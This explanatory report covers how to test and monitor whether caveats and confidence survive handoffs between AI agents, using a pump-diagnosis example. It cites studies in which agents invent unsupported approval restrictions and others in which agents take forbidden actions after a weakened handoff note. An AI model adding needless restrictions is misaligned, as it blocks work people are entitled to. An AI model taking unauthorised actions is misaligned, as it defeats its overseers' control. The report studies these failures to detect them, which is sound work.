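|---|---|---|
| Source, verification status, time, the sender's number | Software that copies the fields | Never, if the fields exist |
| An agent's own confidence | A correction based on past outcomes | The agent gives right and wrong diagnoses similar confidence, and thousands of outcomes are known |
| Doubt in a written summary | An instruction to keep it, and a check that rejects summaries without it | The check keeps rejecting summaries |
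| Which sender to trust | A record of past results that the receiver reads first | A small model ignores the record |

A single plant will rarely have enough known outcomes to train a diagnosing agent. Opening five hundred machines would provide enough data for a simple correction, but Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions for training. Training data for retelling is much easier to produce because it can come from planted cases, so the company that supplies the agents could do that training for many plants at once. It would have to repeat the training for each new model, whereas a fixed record format would keep working.

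## How to test whether sources and confidence survive

After a plant trains its agents or gives them a fixed record to fill in, it must still check whether the night operator learns about the 25% chance that the sensor is faulty. No benchmark in the survey by Wang and colleagues tests the complete provenance chain, so the designer will probably have to build the test.

### The procedure

1. Write cases with exactly known support, and decide which action each one calls for.
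2. Define what will count as a loss before the first run.
3. Run the cases through the real chain, several times each, with its usual prompts, word limits and unrelated log lines.
4. Save everything that each agent receives and produces.
5. Compare every stage with the original record.
6. Give the final message to a receiver who knows nothing else about the case, and record what the receiver decides.
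7. Where the decision is wrong, put the missing caveat back and let the receiver decide again.

About half of the cases should be true and well supported, so that, as in training, a chain can't succeed by marking everything "unverified". Suppose the tester runs 50 doubtful cases, in which the operator should take a hand reading first, and 50 well-supported ones, in which the operator should stop the pump at once. Three invented chains might do as follows:

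| Chain | Hand readings in 50 doubtful cases | Hand readings in 50 well-supported cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the doubts | 47 (94%) | 4 (8%) | 86 points |
| Drops the doubts | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) | 4 points |
| Hedges everything | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) | 6 points |

A tester who looked only at the doubtful cases would rank the third chain first. The difference in the last column is close to zero for both bad chains because the receiver's decision hardly depends on how good the evidence is.

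Tests also need cases that were not used to develop the method being tested. Chu replaced invented restrictions in agents' summaries with neutral filler and measured how often the next agent still asked for confirmation. That share fell from 98% to 59% of runs on the tasks used to develop the method, but only from 85% to 80% on new tasks, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

Testing with the plant's real prompts is important. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier telephone game in which researchers had told 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original faster. A tester who adds such a line may therefore see less drift than the plant's own prompts would produce.

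Models may also notice that they are in an experiment. In the same paper, six recent models read only the instructions from 576 simulations of social behaviour and correctly identified the aim in 65% of cases. Many of those simulations copied famous experiments, so their aim was easier to recognise than that of a planted pump alarm. Still, the planted alarms should look like ordinary ones, with the usual pump numbers and untidy log lines around them.

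### Scoring the message and the decision separately

A handoff note can keep a caveat but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that nobody has approved sharing a document outside the company. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent asks to send the document. In the pump example, the equivalent note would be "Bearing failure, replace tonight; a hand reading can follow." Searching that note for "hand reading" would find the words but would not show that the reading no longer has to come before the replacement.

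Sun and colleagues scored the notes and the actions separately, and the two scores often did not match. After light summarising, 25% of the notes no longer made clear that the missing approval was a reason to stop, but no agent took a forbidden action. In another test, the researchers gave agents the same 64 notes, 95.3% of them damaged, with and without an instruction to check for authorisation first. Agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs without the instruction and 1.6% with it. A tester who looked only at actions would have passed the chain with the instruction, although the next receiver might not be given that instruction.

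The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary handoffs because the researchers deliberately put the notes under pressure, for example with deadlines. The receiving agents also had standard instructions not to treat caveats as a reason to stop.

Step 7 of the procedure shows whether a lost caveat caused a wrong decision. When Sun and colleagues restored the full description of the missing approval in the same 64 notes, forbidden actions fell to zero. The test needs a control because an edit can change behaviour regardless of its content. In Chu's test, replacing false approvals with filler cut unauthorised actions, as reported earlier, while replacing other sentences hardly changed them (25 in 120 runs, against 24 without any edit). For the pump, the tester could add "the sensor may be faulty (25%)" to one copy of the message and a remark of the same length about the weather to another.

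The tester should also give some receivers the diagnosing agent's full record. If they still stop the pump without a hand reading, the receiver is at fault and a better summary won't help.

### What each measure misses

Step 5 needs a way to compare texts. Each of the usual measures has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it compares | A failure at the pump that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | Whether the original claim implies the new one, and the reverse | "A bearing is worn" stays the same, but its status changes to "verified" |
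| Unsupported detail | How much of the new text has no support in the original or the evidence | The summary leaves out the faulty sensor and adds nothing |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the texts are when a model turns their meaning into numbers | "No hand reading" becomes "hand reading" |
| Field-by-field preservation | Whether the source, status and other fields are unchanged | "70%" stays in its field, but the claim next to it changes from "worn" to "failed" |
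| Calibration error | Stated confidence against what proved true | Every alarm gets the same average confidence |
| Human grading | Whatever the graders look for | The graders never saw the original doubt |

The first four come from Cao and Dou's experiment. For entailment, they counted two texts as having the same meaning if each implied the other with a probability of at least 0.30. They chose this seemingly lenient threshold because it best fitted 145 labelled outputs, and they did not report its accuracy on other outputs. Anyone who uses the measure on pump diagnoses should label some of their own outputs and use them to reset the threshold.

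Embedding distance is the easiest measure to run and probably the least useful here. It is

$$1 - \cos\big(e(C_0),\, e(C_i)\big),$$

where $e(C_0)$ and $e(C_i)$ are the lists of numbers for the original claim and for the claim after agent $i$. After five stages of plain text with a single model, the average distance was only 0.104, although 37% of the claims had gained, lost or changed something.

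Their field-by-field check requires a claim to be present but doesn't compare it with the original. At the last stage of the mixed-model chain, 99.9% of outputs passed the check, but 4.3% of the claims no longer had their original meaning. So about 4% of outputs had an intact record attached to a changed claim. A field can also be wrong from the start. Shi and colleagues point out that it can hide doubt about whether its value is correct.

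Calibration error needs outcomes, which planted cases supply. The tester sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence and calculates

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert c_b - a_b \rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $c_b$ their average stated confidence and $a_b$ the share that proved true. The tester does this once with the sender's figures and once with the receiver's.

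Suppose the sender assigns 90% confidence to 50 alarms, of which 45 are real, and 50% confidence to another 50, of which 25 are real. The sender's calibration error is zero. If a summarising agent then writes "70%" on all 100 alarms, the calibration error is still zero because 70 of them are real, but every figure has moved by 20 points and the operator can no longer tell the two groups apart. The tester should therefore also average the absolute difference between the sender's and the receiver's figures across all claims, which here is 20 points.

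People can notice things that no formula looks for, but they disagree, and raw agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Chu and a pair of AI readers agreed on 78% of 60 items. Because most items were easy to label the same way, chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, so kappa was only 0.38.

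The two AI readers had agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.82 and 1.00, but they were copies of the same model, so they probably shared their mistakes. A second person who read 30 of the items agreed well with Chu, at 0.81. A plant that uses a model as a grader should therefore compare its grades with people's for each field. In Sun and colleagues' study, five model judges agreed with one another 93% of the time on whether a note still showed who had to resolve the problem. The judges' majority verdict matched the researchers' automatic checker on only 65% of notes, which suggests that the judges and the checker used different definitions.

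### From one stage to the whole chain

In Cao and Dou's single-model runs, the five stages preserved provenance in 90.5%, 84.3%, 91.9%, 93.6% and 91.5% of cases. Someone reading those figures might conclude that the chain works about nine times in ten. If failures at different stages were independent, the share of chains that passed at every stage would be

$$0.905 \times 0.843 \times 0.919 \times 0.936 \times 0.915 \approx 60\%.$$

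Cao and Dou did not measure this share, and failures may well not be independent, but the stage figures limit it. It can't exceed 84.3%, the rate at the weakest stage. The failure rates add up to 48%, so it can't fall below about 52%, which would be the share if no chain failed twice.

The true figure is probably above 60%. Five models each ran their own chains, and the weaker ones probably failed repeatedly. If one model had caused every failure, the other four would have passed every chain, so at least 80% of all chains would have passed.

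The result is much clearer for the mixed-model chain. Its stages scored 100%, 100%, 99.7%, 64.6% and 99.9%, so at most 64.6% of chains passed every stage. The last stage could still score 99.9% because the check covers only one stage at a time.

A tester who has saved every stage can avoid this arithmetic by comparing the final record with the first and passing a chain only if everything survived. The stage scores are still useful for finding which agent is failing.

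A chain can also lose caveats because its last message is short. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* separates the effect of compressing once from that of compressing repeatedly. A plant can do the same by having one agent cut the original record to the final length in a single step. If that summary loses as many caveats as the full chain does, removing stages won't help, and the operator needs a longer message.

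### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tester runs 100 cases and no caveat gets lost. The true loss rate could still be about 3%, because a chain with that rate would have a clean run of 100 about one time in twenty. The largest rate $p$ that is compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, solves

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 3\%.$$

The limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so 300 trials lower it to 1% and 3,000 to 0.1%. A plant with forty alarms a night and a 3% loss rate would lose more than one caveat a night on average.

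The calculation assumes independent trials. Running 20 cases five times each doesn't provide 100 independent trials, because a chain that handles a case well once will probably do so again. Repeating cases also can't reveal failures in kinds of case the tester didn't think to include. Of the 64 unsupported restrictions that Chu's readers confirmed during development, 61 came from just three of the 24 task templates. A tester who left out those three templates would have missed all but three of the restrictions. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to write more kinds of case than to repeat the same ones.

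### What hospital checklists can and can't measure

Hospitals mostly test handoffs by having an observer tick off items on a checklist. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the ISBAR structured handover observation tool*, describe a typical 25-item checklist for patients leaving intensive care. The observer gives one point for each item the nurse mentions. Two observers' totals for 50 recorded handoffs were closely correlated (0.885).

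A handoff can mention every item and still get some wrong or fail to make the receiver understand them, and Ni and colleagues say that a complete handover is not necessarily an effective one. Ratings of overall quality cover more but are less reliable. *Assessing the quality of patient handovers between ambulance services and emergency department* reports agreement of only 0.52 for one such tool, and a median score of 61.5 on a scale from 14 to 70. When nearly every handoff scores close to the top, the scores don't help identify which ones need attention.

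A test with planted cases avoids the first problem because the tester knows what is true, while observers on a ward usually don't. In the Geneva simulation reported by Huber and colleagues, three senior doctors had to agree on what mattered in each case. By their standard, only 37% of what the participants passed on was relevant, but another group of experts might have drawn up a different list.

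Some hospital methods are worth copying, though. *Handover of Critical Patients in Urgent Care and Emergency Settings*, a review of assessment tools, describes one in which everyone involved answers five short questions immediately after the handoff, and the score is how closely their answers match. This tests what people understood, not just what somebody said. For the pump, one question could be "What could be wrong other than the bearing?" Testers should also compare the answers with the original record, since the sender and receiver may agree on something false.

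It is unclear whether more complete handoffs lead to better outcomes. The nine-hospital I-PASS study found less harm after a programme of several changes, so more complete handoffs alone may not explain the improvement. *Daily handover in surgery* reviewed 41 studies and found that 93% of them had a before-and-after design, as I-PASS did. The outcomes they measured included 27 types related to the handoff process but only 12 related to patients.

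A randomised trial would be better evidence. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports one with 18 teams at a Vancouver hospital. Half the teams got 45 minutes of training, rules on which patients to hand over, and a fixed time and place for handoffs. They handed over 63 patients per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 47 for the other teams. Reviewers found medical errors in 4.8% of the patients handed over by the trained teams and 4.1% of those handed over by the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

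This doesn't show that better handoffs are useless. The trial measured how many patients the doctors handed over, not how completely they described them. It was also too small to reliably detect a 23% drop in errors, the reduction in the I-PASS study, because that would have meant only about two fewer errors in total among the trained teams.

The evidence is clearer for agents. In Sun and colleagues' study, which items survived mattered more than how many. Repeated compression damaged 97% of the notes and led to forbidden actions in 32% of cases. Leaving the missing approval for the next agent to sort out damaged fewer notes, 77%, but led to forbidden actions in 61% of cases. In a separate comparison, agents took the forbidden action in 81% of cases when nobody repaired the notes. Restoring only the "stop" label reduced this to zero, while restoring only the description of the missing approval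 left it at 73%. A plant should therefore count wrong decisions directly rather than treat a completeness score as a measure of safety.

### Sampling live handoffs

Planted cases can't cover everything that happens in service, so someone should also check a random sample of real handoffs. The checker compares the line the operator read with the diagnosing agent's record. They can do this even if nobody will know for weeks whether the bearing was worn.

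The sample has to include handoffs that ended well. An operator who takes a hand reading out of habit will make the right decision even after a bad summary, and an investigation that starts from accidents would miss that summary. At 20 handoffs a week, fifteen weeks without a failure give 300 trials and an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, provided that nothing in the chain changed. The plant can also check every costly decision, but it should leave those checks out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

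Checking has to continue after the first good results. Ni and colleagues cite evidence that hospital staff may follow a handoff format less closely over time without evaluation and feedback. An agent's handoffs can also change over time as people edit its prompts.

### Tracing a wrong action back to its source

If the operator shuts down a healthy pump, the failure becomes visible at the shutdown, but its cause may be several stages earlier. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the decisive step by examining what would have happened if someone had corrected a step and let the run continue. A run can have more than one decisive step.

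Researchers differ on which step to blame for a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the point at which the system missed its last chance to recover. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, blame the earliest step that caused the failure. Suppose a summarising agent writes "the pump has a bearing failure", and a reviewing agent that is supposed to compare summaries with the original record approves it. The reviewing agent is responsible under the first rule and the summarising agent under the second, but the plant needs to fix both.

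Models are not yet good at tracing a failure to the step that caused it. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An automated method, given the correct answer to the task and everything each agent had received and produced, identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases but the responsible step in only 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs, it identified the step in 19%, so logs need to keep inputs as well as outputs. With the full records, rerunning the system from the suspected steps raised the share of steps identified to 33.3%.

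Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so there seem to have been only 28 of them, too few to rank the models reliably.

A typical mistake is to blame the step that stated the wrong conclusion. In an example from *AgentHallu* (2026), a person gave an agent an unverified claim at step 8, and the agent repeated it at step 10. The model DeepSeek-V3.1 blamed step 10. A model investigating the pump might similarly blame the operator.

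Tracing a lost caveat should be much easier than solving these general puzzles if the caveat has its own field, because an ordinary program can then find the agent that dropped it. A language model is needed only if the caveat was in free text. To learn whether the loss mattered, the investigator restores the caveat where it was dropped, reruns the later stages several times and sees whether the final decision changes.

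### Retesting after a change

A new model can behave differently in any role, so the plant should run the planted cases again before it switches. It should do the same after changing a prompt, because even one sentence can change what agents write. In Chu's experiments, agents had the instruction "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still requested necessary approvals almost as often, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205 before.

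The tester should give the old and new models the same cases and compare the results case by case. Even then, a small difference is weak evidence. Suppose the old model loses the caveat in 2 of 100 cases and the new one in 6 others. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The tester would need more cases before rejecting the new model, and could concentrate on the kinds in which it failed.

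Each retest should repeat some cases, so that results remain comparable over the years, and include some new ones, in case somebody has tuned the prompts to the old ones. Chu has published a version of the test software meant to work with other models, but it has so far run only against simulated models. The software tests permissions, so a plant would have to add its own cases about sensors and bearings.
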